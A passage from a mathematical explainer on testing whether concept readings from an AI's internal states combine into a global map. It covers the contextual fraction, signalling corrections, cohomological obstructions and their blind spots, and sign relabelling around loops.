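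This gives λ ≤ 3(1 − p), and the contextual fraction is exactly 3p − 2.

At p = 0.9 it is 0.7. One solution to the linear program gives each of the six mixed assignments a weight of 0.05, for a total of 0.3. A second program, called the dual, gives a short proof that no solution has a larger total. It assigns a non-negative multiplier to each row of M so that the multipliers in every column add up to at least 1. The total weight then cannot exceed the sum of the entries of v, each times its row's multiplier. Here the multipliers can be 1 for the six rows where a pair matches and 0 for the others, since every assignment has at least one matching pair. Each matching row has frequency 0.05, so the sum is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. Readers can check these numbers without running either program.

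At p = 0.9 every combination occurs in every setting, so the records are neither strongly nor logically contextual. The example with two matching settings and one random setting is logically contextual, yet its contextual fraction is only 0.5, so a higher grade doesn't always mean a larger fraction. The grades are also fragile. If one enforcement decision in a thousand gives a previously unseen combination, the grade can drop, while the fraction changes only slightly.

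### How often readings must disagree

The contextual fraction has a direct interpretation for an ordinary computer. Suppose every context samples states from the same distribution, and the state and the context together determine each reading. A state is *consistent* if each concept has the same reading in every context that includes that concept. The readings on a consistent state combine into one global assignment g. Let b_g be the probability of drawing a consistent state whose assignment is g.

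These weights satisfy Mb ≤ v. For any combination in a context, the corresponding entry of Mb is the probability that the state is consistent and gives that combination. This cannot exceed the probability that the state gives that combination, which is the recorded frequency. The total weight, which is the probability of a consistent state, is therefore at most the non-contextual fraction, and so

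$$\mathrm{CF} \le P(\text{two contexts give different readings of some concept})$$

Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues (2023) prove the same bound by a different argument in *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments*. Both proofs require deterministic readings, so any random seed must again count as part of the state.

A contextual fraction of 0.7 thus implies that on at least 70% of states, at least one concept has two different readings. It doesn't show which concept, but the disagreement rates of the three concepts must add up to at least 0.7, so at least one concept has inconsistent readings on more than 23% of states. These minimum rates are attainable. For example, a machine could read one of the six mixed assignments consistently on 30% of states and behave like the two-state machine, with its two opposite readings of benefit, on the other 70%.

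If researchers run all the probes on the same saved states and find disagreements on only 20% of them, a contextual fraction of 0.7 must have another source, such as settings that sampled different states.

### Sampling error

Even if a global map exists, marginals estimated from a finite sample almost never match exactly. The equation Mb = v will then have no solution because of sampling error alone, so researchers have to judge whether the contextual fraction is larger than chance could explain.

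In the noisy example with p = 2/3, the three probabilities sum to 2, the largest sum a global section allows. With 100 independent decisions in each setting, each estimate of p has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, and the sum of the three has one of about 8.2 points. In about half of all samples, the estimated sum would exceed 2 and violate the inequality, even though a global section exists. At p = 0.9, the sum exceeds 2 by 0.7 and has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In more complex cases, a researcher can fit the closest global distribution, simulate many samples of the same size from it, and see how often they produce a contextual fraction at least as large as the observed one.

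Vallée and colleagues prove that small errors cannot change the contextual fraction abruptly. If two sets of records are within ε of each other, by a measure based on total variation distance, their fractions differ by at most ε times the number of contexts. With three contexts, an error of 0.02 can change the fraction by at most 0.06. Their paper deals mainly with systematic errors, which a larger sample does not remove.

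### Signalling

Signalling occurs when a concept's frequency changes systematically with the other concepts someone reads beside it. If a language model judges a decision fair in 60% of cases when also asked about autonomy, but in 40% when also asked about benefit, the records are incompatible and no global section exists. However, a change in the wording or order of the questions could be enough to explain the difference.

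The linear program for the contextual fraction still runs on such data, but its result includes the effect of signalling. To separate signalling from contextuality, Vallée and colleagues define the *signalling fraction* as 1 minus the largest share of the records that a compatible family can account for. They calculate it by maximising the total of b subject to Mb ≤ v and Mb ≥ 0, while allowing individual weights in b to be negative. This works because signed weights can produce every compatible family and nothing else.

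Vallée applies both programs to a quantum experiment that Radek Lapkiewicz and colleagues published in 2011. The experiment has five observables, measured in pairs around a ring, and the two in each pair differ about 89% of the time on average. One observable has a frequency of 47.3% in one pair and 42.9% in the next, so there is some signalling. The contextual fraction is 0.447 and the signalling fraction is 0.065.

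The experimenters had to implement one of the observables differently in its two contexts. If we treat these implementations as separate observables, the ring becomes a chain, on which every compatible family has a global section. The contextual fraction then falls to 0.065, which equals the signalling fraction and is due entirely to mismatched marginals. A researcher who suspects that "fairness" has different meanings in allocation and enforcement could split the concept in the same way, but this would remove the cycle whether or not the suspicion was right.

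### Correcting for signalling

A simple correction is to compare the two fractions. Let s be the signalling fraction, so that a compatible family e′ accounts for a share 1 − s of the records. Any global description of part of e′ also describes part of the full records, after multiplying its weights by 1 − s. It follows that

$$\mathrm{CF}(e) \le s + (1-s)\,\mathrm{CF}(e')$$

If the contextual fraction is larger than s, the compatible part must be contextual. For the Lapkiewicz data, that part has a contextual fraction of at least (0.447 − 0.065)/0.935, or about 0.41.

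Interpreting this as a correction for context-dependent readings requires assuming that the readings depend on context for at most a fraction s of the states. Vallée and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong, because context dependence can cancel out in the averages, as it does in the two-state machine.

*Contextuality-by-Default*, a framework developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, treats fairness in allocation and fairness in enforcement as two different variables. If fairness holds with frequency q in one context and q′ in the other, the two readings must differ in at least |q − q′| of cases. The data are contextual if no joint distribution of all the readings reaches this minimum for every concept at once. When there is no signalling, every minimum is 0, and the data are contextual exactly when no global section exists.

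Vallée and colleagues, who propose the rival method, say this limits hidden dependence on context, for each concept, to exactly the amount visible in the frequencies. They prefer an adjustable limit based on physical assumptions about the experiment. In both methods, a positive result means that readings depend on context more than the frequencies alone show. Neither method rules out an ordinary mechanism like the two-state machine.

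The methods can disagree even in the three-concept example. Suppose the pairs are ordered around the loop as autonomy–benefit, benefit–fairness and fairness–autonomy, and that in each setting only the first concept holds in 57.5% of decisions, only the second in 32.5%, both in 5% and neither in 5%. Each concept then holds in 62.5% of decisions when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. The contextual fraction is still 0.7, because the matching rows and the solution of the linear program have not changed. The signalling fraction is 0.25, so the comparison of fractions gives a positive result.

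Contextuality-by-Default finds no contextuality in the records. The two readings of each concept must differ in at least 25% of cases, and one joint distribution can reach all three minimums at once. In this distribution, the readings of all three concepts agree in 30% of cases, only one concept's readings differ in 67.5% (22.5% each for autonomy, benefit and fairness), and all three concepts' readings differ in the remaining 2.5%. The observed changes in frequency across the three concepts are together large enough to explain the records.

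Sheaf methods can also be stricter. For example, a threshold based on the error bound of Vallée and colleagues grows with the number of contexts. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2022), in *A Model of Anaphoric Ambiguities using Sheaf Theoretic Quantum-like Contextuality and BERT*, applied a sheaf criterion for signalling data to probabilities from BERT, an early language model. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) used a much larger set of BERT examples and classed about 71% of them as contextual under Contextuality-by-Default, but about 0.15% under the sheaf method. Researchers should therefore choose a correction before they see the data, and report the uncorrected tables too.

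The choice of correction matters less for the Lapkiewicz experiment, because its observed contextual fraction of 0.447 exceeds the thresholds that Vallée and colleagues give for three different corrections. Those thresholds are 0.041 for the experimenters' own correction, 0.072 for Vallée and colleagues' correction, and 0.234 for an analysis with Contextuality-by-Default.

Another possible source of error is a reading that changes when repeated. Vallée and colleagues let each state's readings depart from determinism by at most η and depend on the context by at most σ. They prove that the contextual fraction cannot exceed η if σ + 2η is less than 1. In an experiment with two kinds of ions, repeated measurements agreed at least 97% of the time, and Vallée and colleagues use this to estimate η at about 0.06. The contextual fraction of that experiment, computed with Vallée's package, is 0.263.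 Repeating a measurement is informative only if the first measurement leaves the state unchanged.

### Larger sets of concepts

M has one column for each global assignment, so n concepts with two values each give 2ⁿ columns. Ten concepts give 1,024 columns, twenty give about a million and thirty give more than a billion. The number of rows may grow much more slowly, since thirty concepts read in pairs around a ring give only 120 rows. In Vallée's benchmarks on rings, the running time for both fractions grew at least exponentially with the number of observables, with either of two standard solvers.

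A simpler test works for a ring of n two-valued concepts. It assigns each neighbouring pair the statement "they match" or "they differ", with an odd number of "differ" statements in total. No assignment of values to the concepts satisfies all n statements, because a value that changes an odd number of times around the ring cannot return to where it started. In a global section, the probabilities of the n statements therefore add up to at most n − 1. According to *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019), a contextual family on a ring violates exactly one inequality of this kind, and the size of the violation gives the contextual fraction.

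You can find that inequality by choosing the more frequent statement for each pair. If this gives an even number of "differ" statements, you then switch the pair whose two frequencies are closest to one half. For the five observables of Lapkiewicz and colleagues, all five statements are "they differ". Their frequencies add up to about 4.45, which exceeds 4 by about 0.45, in agreement with the linear program.

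For other covers, a researcher can test smaller parts first. Abramsky and colleagues prove that the contextual fraction never increases when one drops concepts or merges values, such as "slightly unfair" and "very unfair". A failure among three concepts therefore rules out a global map for all thirty. Success on every small part does not guarantee a global map. In the earlier example of four concepts read in triples, every three have a joint distribution, but the four together have none.

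Testing whether the data are strongly contextual doesn't require the frequencies. Abramsky and Brandenburger show that this is a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program searches for an assignment that gives a permitted combination in every context. Such a program can often rule out many assignments at once, without listing them, although the worst cases remain hard. The cohomological test also avoids listing assignments, because it uses linear algebra instead of a search, but it misses some cases where no global map exists.

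## Computing the cohomological obstruction and knowing what it misses

The direct test has one unknown for each global assignment, so thirty two-valued concepts require more than a billion unknowns. In *The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa (2011) give a test with one unknown for each possible assignment within a single context. If researchers read the thirty concepts in neighboring pairs around a ring, this test has at most 120 unknowns and 60 equations for the overlaps.

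The test uses only which combinations of values occur in each context, not how often they occur. It assigns an *obstruction class* to one of these combinations, such as "autonomy without benefit". If the class is nonzero, no global map exists, but if it is zero, a global map may or may not exist.

### Integer combinations

For each context C, let S(C) be the set of combinations of values that occur there. In the invented triangle, S(care) has two elements, "only autonomy" and "only benefit". For a smaller set U of concepts in C, S(U) is the set of combinations in S(C) restricted to U. If the records are compatible, every context that contains U gives the same S(U).

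Cohomology requires adding and subtracting local assignments, but "only autonomy" minus "only benefit" has no obvious meaning. Abramsky and colleagues therefore use formal sums, called *integer combinations* here. An integer combination over C assigns an integer to each element of S(C), and F(C) is the set of all integer combinations over C. For example, 3 × "only autonomy" − 2 × "only benefit" belongs to F(care). Integer combinations restrict to U as probability distributions do, by adding the coefficients of elements that agree on U. On benefit, the example becomes 3 × "benefit 0" − 2 × "benefit 1". A single local assignment counts as the integer combination that assigns 1 to it and 0 to everything else.

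### The nerve, cochains and the coboundary

The *nerve* of a cover records which contexts overlap. It has a point for each context, an edge for every two contexts that share a concept, a filled triangle for every three contexts that all share a concept, and so on. Any two of the contexts care, allocation and enforcement share a concept, but no concept belongs to all three, so their nerve is a hollow triangle.

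A *0-cochain* c assigns an integer combination cᵢ in F(Cᵢ) to each context. A *1-cochain* z assigns to each edge an integer combination zᵢⱼ over the concepts that the two contexts share. The *coboundary* δ⁰ turns a 0-cochain into a 1-cochain by taking differences:

$$(\delta^0 c)_{ij} = c_i|_{C_i \cap C_j} - c_j|_{C_i \cap C_j}$$

All these differences are zero exactly when the integer combinations agree on every overlap, so that they form a compatible family. The next coboundary goes from edges to filled triangles:

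$$(\delta^1 z)_{ijk} = z_{ij} - z_{ik} + z_{jk}$$

with each term restricted to the concepts that all three contexts share. A 1-cochain with δ¹z = 0 is a *cocycle*. Every coboundary is a cocycle, because (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (cᵢ − cₖ) + (cⱼ − cₖ) = 0, but there may be other cocycles. The first *Čech cohomology group* treats two cocycles as the same if they differ by a coboundary. Its elements are called classes, and the zero class consists of the coboundaries.

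### The class of one local assignment

Take a combination s₁ that occurs in context C₁. In every other context Cᵢ, choose a combination sᵢ that agrees with s₁ on the concepts Cᵢ shares with C₁, which is always possible when the records are compatible. The chosen combinations may still disagree on concepts outside C₁, and z = δ⁰(s₁, …, sₙ) lists those disagreements.

We ask whether adjusting the other sᵢ can remove the disagreements while leaving s₁ alone. An allowed correction c′ is therefore a 0-cochain in which every c′ᵢ restricts to 0 on the concepts shared with C₁, so c′₁ = 0. The list z also restricts to 0 on those concepts, since sᵢ and sⱼ both agree with s₁ wherever they meet C₁. Cochains with this property define a *relative* cohomology group, and the obstruction class γ(s₁) is the class of z in that group.

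By construction, z is the coboundary of (s₁, …, sₙ), but that family is not an allowed correction, because its first entry is s₁ instead of 0. So the class of z need not be zero. The class also does not depend on which sᵢ we chose. Any two choices differ by an allowed correction, so their lists of disagreements differ by the coboundary of that correction.

Abramsky and colleagues prove that γ(s₁) = 0 exactly when there is a compatible family of integer combinations r₁, …, rₙ with r₁ = s₁. The proof assumes a cover in which a chain of overlapping contexts connects any two contexts.

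Suppose first that the class is zero. Then z = δ⁰c′ for some allowed correction c′. Let rᵢ = sᵢ − c′ᵢ. This family has coboundary z − z = 0, so it is compatible, and r₁ = s₁ because c′₁ = 0.

Now suppose a compatible family with r₁ = s₁ exists, and let c′ᵢ = sᵢ − rᵢ. On the concepts shared with C₁, both sᵢ and rᵢ agree with s₁, so c′ᵢ restricts to 0 there and the correction is allowed. Its coboundary is z − 0 = z, so the class is zero.

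One can therefore run the test without calculating any cohomology groups:

1. Give an unknown whole number to every combination that occurs in every context.
2. For each overlap between two contexts, write equations that make their restrictions equal.
3. In one context, set the unknown of the chosen combination to 1 and the others to 0.
4. Look for a solution in whole numbers, and repeat for each combination.

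Lichter and Pago (2024) note in *Limitations of Affine Integer Relaxations for Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that computers can solve such systems in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. This would probably be impossible if the unknowns also had to be non-negative, because the test could then solve problems with no known fast method.

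If s₁ extends to an actual global assignment that fits every context, the restrictions of that assignment solve the equations. So if the class is non-zero, s₁ has no such extension and the records are logically contextual. If every class is non-zero, the records are strongly contextual.

### The three-concept example in full

Two combinations occur in each setting of the invented triangle, so there are six unknowns.

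| Setting | Only the first | Only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Care (autonomy, benefit) | a | b |
| Allocation (benefit, fairness) | c | d |
| Enforcement (autonomy, fairness) | e | f |

Care and allocation share benefit. In care, benefit holds only in the combination with coefficient b, and in allocation only in the one with coefficient c. So b = c, and the combinations without benefit give a = d. In the same way, fairness gives d = f and c = e, and autonomy gives a = e and b = f. All six unknowns are therefore equal, since a = d = f = b = c = e.

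Extending "only autonomy" from care decisions requires a = 1 and b = 0, which is impossible if a = b. The same happens for each of the other five combinations. All six obstruction classes are non-zero, so the test correctly identifies the records as strongly contextual.

The definition of the class gives the same answer. Starting from "only autonomy" in care, we need benefit 0 in the allocation record, so we must choose "only fairness" there. We need autonomy 1 in the enforcement record, so we must choose "only autonomy" there. These two choices differ on fairness, so z is "fairness 1" − "fairness 0" on that overlap and 0 on the others. A correction in allocation is allowed only if it restricts to 0 on benefit. The two combinations in allocation have different values of benefit, so their coefficients cannot cancel, and the only allowed correction is 0. The same is true in enforcement, so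 no allowed correction can remove the difference on fairness.

Compare this with a ring of four concepts: autonomy, benefit, fairness and honesty. Suppose exactly one concept holds in each of the four neighbouring pairs. Let x₁, …, x₄ be the coefficients of "only the first" and y₁, …, y₄ those of "only the second", going round the ring. Each shared concept is second in one pair and first in the next, so the equations are

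$$x_1 = y_2 = x_3 = y_4 = x_1, \qquad y_1 = x_2 = y_3 = x_4 = y_1$$

The x and y of a pair no longer have to be equal. Setting x₁ to 1 and y₁ to 0 gives a solution in which autonomy and fairness hold while benefit and honesty do not. This is an ordinary global assignment, so the zero class is correct. In a ring with an odd number of concepts, following the equations once around from x₁ leads to y₁, which makes extension impossible.

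Abramsky and colleagues turn this into a quick check for any connected cover where exactly one concept holds in each context. Suppose some obstruction class is zero. The overlap equations then give each concept m a single coefficient kₘ, the same in all its contexts, and the coefficients in each context add up to 1. If concept m belongs to dₘ contexts, adding up over all N contexts gives

$$N = \sum_m d_m k_m$$

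Any number that divides every dₘ must therefore divide N. The triangle fails this condition because it has three contexts and each concept belongs to two of them, but 2 does not divide 3. A well-known quantum example has 18 measurements in nine contexts of four, with each measurement in two contexts, and it fails because 2 does not divide 9. The same counting argument settled Specker's parable, and it still works when some coefficients are negative.

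### A failure that the test misses

Hardy's table is logically but not strongly contextual, and it shows what can go wrong. The table below has zeros in the same places as Hardy's, but its frequencies are invented.

| Concepts read | Both hold | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, benefit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy, honesty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
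| Fairness, benefit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fairness, honesty | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The records are compatible. Autonomy and benefit each hold in 70% of decisions wherever they appear, and fairness and honesty in 40%.

In 10% of the decisions in the first row, neither autonomy nor benefit holds. In a global assignment with this combination, honesty would have to hold because autonomy and honesty are never both absent, and fairness would have to hold because fairness and benefit are never both absent. But fairness and honesty never hold together, so the combination cannot be extended to a global assignment, and no global map exists.

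The direct test detects this. Autonomy and benefit match with frequency 0.6, and the other three pairs differ with frequencies 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 3.2. By the rule for rings, a global section allows a total of at most 3, so the contextual fraction is 0.2.

The cohomological test finds nothing. For the combination "neither" in the first row, Abramsky and colleagues give a solution that reads as follows with these concepts:

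| Concepts read | Integer combination |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, benefit | neither |
| Autonomy, honesty | only autonomy + only honesty − both |
| Fairness, benefit | only fairness |
| Fairness, honesty | only fairness |

In the second row, "only autonomy" contributes +1 to "autonomy 1" and "both" contributes −1, so they cancel. "Only honesty" contributes +1 to "autonomy 0", which matches the first row. The two terms in which honesty holds also cancel, leaving +1 on "honesty 0", which matches the last row. The other overlaps agree directly. So the class is zero even though the combination has no extension. Every other combination in the table has an extension, so all the obstruction classes are zero.

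### Why negative weights cause misses

The integer combination in the second row uses only cases that occur, but because it subtracts one of them, it has the same marginals as "neither autonomy nor honesty", a case that never occurs. The equations compare only marginals on the overlaps, so they cannot distinguish the two.

A diagram shows when this can happen in a ring of pairs. It has a point for each value of the two concepts in one context, and a line between two values whenever they occur together. For autonomy and honesty, the lines connect "autonomy 0" to "honesty 1", "honesty 1" to "autonomy 1", and "autonomy 1" to "honesty 0". With coefficients +1, −1 and +1 on these three lines, the values in the middle cancel and only the two ends, "autonomy 0" and "honesty 0", remain.

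The same alternating signs work on any longer path. If the lines connect all the values in a context, then for any pair of values, some integer combination of the lines has that pair as its marginals. That context can then compensate for any disagreement elsewhere in the ring. In the triangle, each context has two separate lines, so no path connects the values on one line to those on the other.

In the direct test, signed weights on global assignments could reproduce any compatible records, so finding a signed solution did not show whether the records were contextual. The cohomological test also uses signed weights, but it can still detect failures because it adds two restrictions. It fixes one combination exactly, and it gives no coefficient to combinations that never occur in a context.

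Rare combinations can therefore weaken the test. Suppose that in the triangle, enforcement decisions sometimes have both autonomy and fairness. The other two settings stay as they were, and the frequencies are adjusted to keep the records compatible. "Only benefit" in care still has no extension, but its class is now zero. The test detects the failure only if we start from "only autonomy" or "only fairness" in enforcement, so researchers should calculate the class of every combination. Even this can miss the failure. If care decisions also sometimes have both autonomy and benefit, every class becomes zero, yet "only benefit" still has no extension.

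### Contradictions between linear equations

In 2015 Abramsky and colleagues identified a large set of cases in which the test cannot miss. Suppose the values are numbers that one can add and multiply, such as 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0. Every combination that occurs in a context may satisfy some linear equation. If all such equations, taken from all the contexts, have no common solution, the records allow an *all-versus-nothing* argument, a name from the physicist David Mermin. The triangle is an example:

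$$A + B = 1, \qquad B + F = 1, \qquad A + F = 1$$

By the same count as for Specker's boxes, these equations have no common solution.

Their theorem says that every obstruction class is non-zero whenever such an argument exists. To see why, suppose one class were zero and take the compatible family r of integer combinations that this implies. Give each concept i the value

$$v_i = \sum_{s} r_C(s)\, s(i)$$

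calculated in any context C that contains it. The sum depends only on the marginal of r on that concept, so every context gives the same vᵢ. The coefficients in each context also add up to 1, because they do so in the context with the fixed combination, and compatible families have the same total in every connected context. If every s in C satisfies a linear equation with right-hand side b, the values vᵢ satisfy it too, since their weighted sum is b times 1. So the vᵢ would solve all the equations at once, which contradicts the assumption that no common solution exists.

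Negative coefficients cause no problem here because the linear equations still hold when they are allowed. But the excluded combinations in the Hardy table do not come from linear equations. Written as pairs of numbers, "only autonomy" plus "only honesty" minus "both" is (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0), which is the excluded combination. Any linear equation that holds for the other three combinations also holds for this one.

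Statements such as "exactly one of them holds", "they match" or "an even number hold" are linear. "They never both hold" and "fairness never holds without honesty" are not, because each excludes only one combination out of four, which no linear equation can do. Nobody has measured which kind is more common among value concepts, but a rule that one value requires another seems at least as natural as a rule about whether an even or odd number of values hold. This would make the test less useful for values than for the quantum examples it was designed for.

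The cohomological obstruction works very well in quantum physics. The 2011 computer checks found non-zero classes for every combination in two well-known examples, a three-particle GHZ state and the Peres–Mermin square. The square has nine measurements arranged in a grid, with an odd number of 1s in each row and an even number in each column, so the total number of 1s would therefore be odd when counted by rows but even when counted by columns. According to the 2015 paper, all quantum examples of strong contextuality known at that time were of the all-versus-nothing type.

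Those checks used arithmetic modulo 2. This is enough to prove a failure, because any integer solution would remain a solution after replacing each number with its remainder on division by 2. But a solution modulo 2 doesn't show that the integer class is zero. Some contradictions appear only modulo 3, for example, and computing with integer coefficients misses the least.

### Missing even the strongest failures

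The test does not always recognise strong contextuality. The Hardy table doesn't show this, but a 2011 example from Abramsky and colleagues does. Its contexts are {A, B, C}, {B, D, E}, {C, D, E}, {A, D, F} and {A, E, G}, and exactly one concept must hold in each. No global assignment satisfies this, but the coefficients B = C = 1, A = −1, D = E = 0 and F = G = 2 add up to 1 in every context. They extend the local assignment "only B holds" in {B, D, E}, so the class of that assignment is zero.

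The test still proves that this example has no global map. The second and third contexts share D and E, which forces B and C to have the same coefficient. The combination "only B" in the first context requires B = 1 and C = 0, so its class is non-zero. The test misses only how severe the contradiction is.

Since the example is irregular, with two concepts that each belong to a single context, Abramsky and colleagues conjectured that the test identifies all strong contextuality on suitably symmetric and connected covers. Giovanni Carù disproved this in *On the Cohomology of Contextuality*, using a ring of four concepts with four values each. Suppose we grade autonomy, benefit, fairness and honesty from 0 to 3. His table then corresponds to these rules:

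- Autonomy and benefit have the same grade.
- Autonomy has the same grade as honesty or one grade more.
- Fairness has the same grade as benefit or one grade more.
- Honesty is one grade above fairness, with 0 coming after 3.

If benefit has grade x, then so does autonomy, and honesty has grade x or x − 1. Fairness has grade x or x + 1, so the last rule gives honesty the grade x + 1 or x + 2. With four grades arranged in a circle, x − 1, x, x + 1 and x + 2 are all different, so no grade for honesty satisfies both conditions and no global assignment exists.

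Yet every obstruction class is zero, so the cohomological test completely misses the strongest kind of failure on this small, symmetric cover. The pairs that occur for autonomy and honesty form one connected path through all eight values, and the same is true for fairness and benefit. Whichever combination we start from, at least one of these two contexts is elsewhere in the ring and can absorb the disagreement.

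Carù then looked for the missing information in higher cohomology groups, which also use overlaps of three or more contexts. He defined further obstructions in the odd-numbered groups and showed that if one is zero, all the later ones are too. But for compatible records, every obstruction after the first is zero. Given three contexts Cᵢ, Cⱼ and Cₖ, one can always assign to their overlap the restriction of sⱼ, the combination chosen in the middle context. The terms of the next coboundary then cancel in pairs. Carù suggests that the higher obstructions might be useful for studying signalling instead.

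Another option is to use more of the data's structure. In 2017, Cihan Okay and colleagues developed a second cohomological test for the Pauli operators (a standard set of quantum measurements) and their generalisations. It builds a surface from the contexts and uses the algebra of the operators directly, so it needs no formal sums. Aasnæss (2021), in *Comparing two cohomological obstructions for contextuality*, extended this test to any records with the same algebraic structure. He proved that in this general form the test is no more complete than the Čech test, although he had hoped the extra structure would reduce the number of misses.

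He traces the misses to the formal sums. The original records are only sets of combinations, and allowing them to be added and subtracted introduces solutions that correspond to nothing in the records. Aasnæss calls these misses "false negatives", while Abramsky and Carù call them "false positives" because the equations indicate an extension that doesn't exist. The meaning of either term therefore depends on the paper's convention.

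### Combining the test with a search

The same test is used in computer science for constraint satisfaction problems. Strong contextuality can also be decided by solving a problem of this kind. Ó Conghaile (2022), in *Cohomology in Constraint Satisfaction and Structure Isomorphism*, treats the solutions as global sections.

A standard method called *k-consistency* starts with all partial solutions on at most k variables. It repeatedly deletes any on fewer than k variables that it cannot extend to another variable, and any that contain a deleted partial solution. If no partial solutions remain for some set of at most k variables, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, it may or may not have one. For the triangle with k = 2, the method deletes nothing, because each value of each concept occurs in some permitted combination with each neighbouring concept. With k = 3, it examines all three concepts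 together and finds the contradiction, but no fixed k is enough to detect every unsolvable system of linear equations.

Ó Conghaile's *cohomological k-consistency* adds a check to ordinary k-consistency: whether each partial solution extends over the integers. He proves that this makes the method strictly stronger. It correctly decides whether a system of linear equations with at most k variables per equation has a solution over any finite ring (a finite set with suitable rules for addition and multiplication). This agrees with the 2015 result on all-versus-nothing arguments.

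Lichter and Pago show why it matters that the test fixes a partial solution. They study four other algorithms that look for whole-number solutions without fixing a partial solution in that final step. They construct problems that combine two systems of equations, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3. Solving the combined problem requires solving at least one of the systems, but neither has a solution.

The equations used by these algorithms nevertheless have two fractional solutions, u with denominators that are powers of 2 and w with denominators that are powers of 3. In the simplest case these are halves and thirds, so −2u + 3w contains only whole numbers. It is also a solution because −2 + 3 = 1, so the algorithms accept it and miss the contradiction. The triangle also has a fractional solution like u. If we require only that the coefficients in each setting add up to 1, without fixing a combination,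 setting all six to 1/2 satisfies the equations.

Fixing a partial solution removes this loophole, because it reduces the problem to one of the two systems. Cohomological k-consistency therefore solves these problems for every k ≥ 4. The four other algorithms fail even though a different method solves the whole class in polynomial time.

Lichter and Pago also modify their construction so that cohomological k-consistency fails on it for every fixed k. The resulting problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a very large class of problems. Computer scientists generally expect that no such algorithm exists, so the failure is unsurprising, but the proof doesn't rely on that expectation. Lichter and Pago leave open whether some k is enough for all constraint satisfaction problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

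Someone testing concept maps can remove some misses by reading larger groups of concepts together, but no fixed group size guarantees that a zero result is correct on every cover.

### Which test to use

The direct test is the better choice when the list of global assignments is short enough for a computer to handle. It misses nothing that is in the frequencies, and it measures the size of the failure. With two-valued concepts, it is practical for about ten concepts and often for somewhat more. For a ring of pairs of any length, the single inequality serves the same purpose. In both cases, the cohomological test's only advantage is that it gives a proof that a person can sometimes check by hand.

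With more concepts, the first step is to look at the zeros in the table. If every combination occurs in every context, all the obstruction classes are zero and need not be calculated. This is true of the noisy triangle with p = 0.9, even though its contextual fraction is 0.7. If many combinations never occur, and especially if those that do occur follow rules such as "exactly one" or "an odd number", the cohomological test is worth running on every combination. It makes sense to start with remainders on division by 2, since the calculation is simpler and a failure there makes further calculation unnecessary.

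A non-zero class proves an obstruction only if the combinations recorded as zeros are truly impossible and the contexts allow the same values for the concepts they share. A combination absent from 100 independent decisions could still have a true frequency of about 3%, and treating it as impossible may produce a false obstruction. Before relying on a non-zero class, a researcher should collect more decisions in the contexts whose zeros it depends on, or have an independent reason to think those combinations cannot occur.

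When every class is zero, one can return to the direct test on smaller groups of concepts or use a constraint solver to search for a global assignment. Finding such an assignment would rule out strong contextuality, but not the weaker grades.

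## Local maps that agree only after relabelling

Maps on regions of the AI's states always join if they agree exactly and use the same labels, but separately built maps may use different ones. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the direction in which activations vary most, but it doesn't determine which end is positive. Two researchers who apply it in neighbouring regions could find the same direction and give it opposite signs. Their readings would then disagree on every shared state until one of them reversed the signs.

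A labelling disagreement is harmless between two regions that meet in one place, but in a ring of regions it may be impossible to remove every such disagreement at once.

### Translations and loops

Let fᵢ be the local map on region i. A *translation* gᵢⱼ is a reversible rule that turns the labels of region j into those of region i, so that for every state s in both regions

$$f_i(s) = g_{ij}\, f_j(s)$$

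If a concept map gives a positive or negative number, the translation gᵢⱼ between maps i and j can be multiplication by +1, which keeps the sign, or by −1, which reverses it. If the map gives several numbers, such as coordinates in activation space, the translation can be a rotation. Translating in the opposite direction undoes the change, so gⱼᵢ is the inverse of gᵢⱼ.

Suppose a state lies in three regions, i, j and k. Translating its reading from k to i must give the same result as translating it from k to j and then from j to i, because both results equal fᵢ(s). If the shared states are varied enough to determine the translations, it follows that

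$$g_{ij}\, g_{jk} = g_{ik}$$

One shared state with a non-zero reading is enough for signs, and d independent readings are enough for rotations in d dimensions. If the estimated translations violate this condition, at least one of them is wrong.

When no state lies in all three regions, nothing enforces the condition. A researcher can then translate a label from region to region around the ring and find that it has changed on its return. The *holonomy* of a loop is this net change:

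$$H = g_{12}\, g_{23}\, g_{31}$$

A *global labelling* relabels each region i by a rule hᵢ so that all the maps agree, which requires hᵢgᵢⱼ = hⱼ on every overlap. Every translation then has the form hᵢ⁻¹hⱼ, and around a loop these factors cancel:

$$H = h_1^{-1}h_2\; h_2^{-1}h_3\; h_3^{-1}h_1 = 1$$

There is therefore no global labelling if the relabellings around even one loop fail to return the labels to where they started. When a global labelling exists, the relabelled maps agree exactly, so the earlier proof for regions shows that they join into a global map.

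Even two local maps can fail to combine into a global map if their regions meet in two separate places, like two half-circles that form a ring. Their readings might match at one meeting point and have opposite signs at the other. Each meeting point then needs its own translation, and crossing at one point and returning through the other makes a loop.

Relabelling is justified only if the labels are arbitrary. If people have marked examples as fair or unfair in both regions, the signs already have a meaning. A translation of −1 then means that the two maps classify the same cases in opposite ways, and reversing one map would only hide the disagreement.

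### Fixing labels along a spanning tree

A researcher doesn't need to try every combination of labels or check every loop. The regions and their overlaps form a graph, with a point for each region and an edge for each overlap. If the edges connect all the regions, the graph has a *spanning tree*, which is a set of edges that still connects every region but contains no loop.

1. Estimate the translation on each edge from the states that the two regions share.
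2. Choose a spanning tree and keep the labels of one region, the root.
3. Move outward along the tree, relabelling each new region to match the one before it.
4. Check whether the new labels agree on every edge outside the tree.

If the labels agree across every edge, they form a global labelling. If they disagree across some edge, that edge and the path through the tree between its ends form a loop with non-trivial holonomy. A global labelling therefore exists whenever labels carried around any loop come back unchanged.

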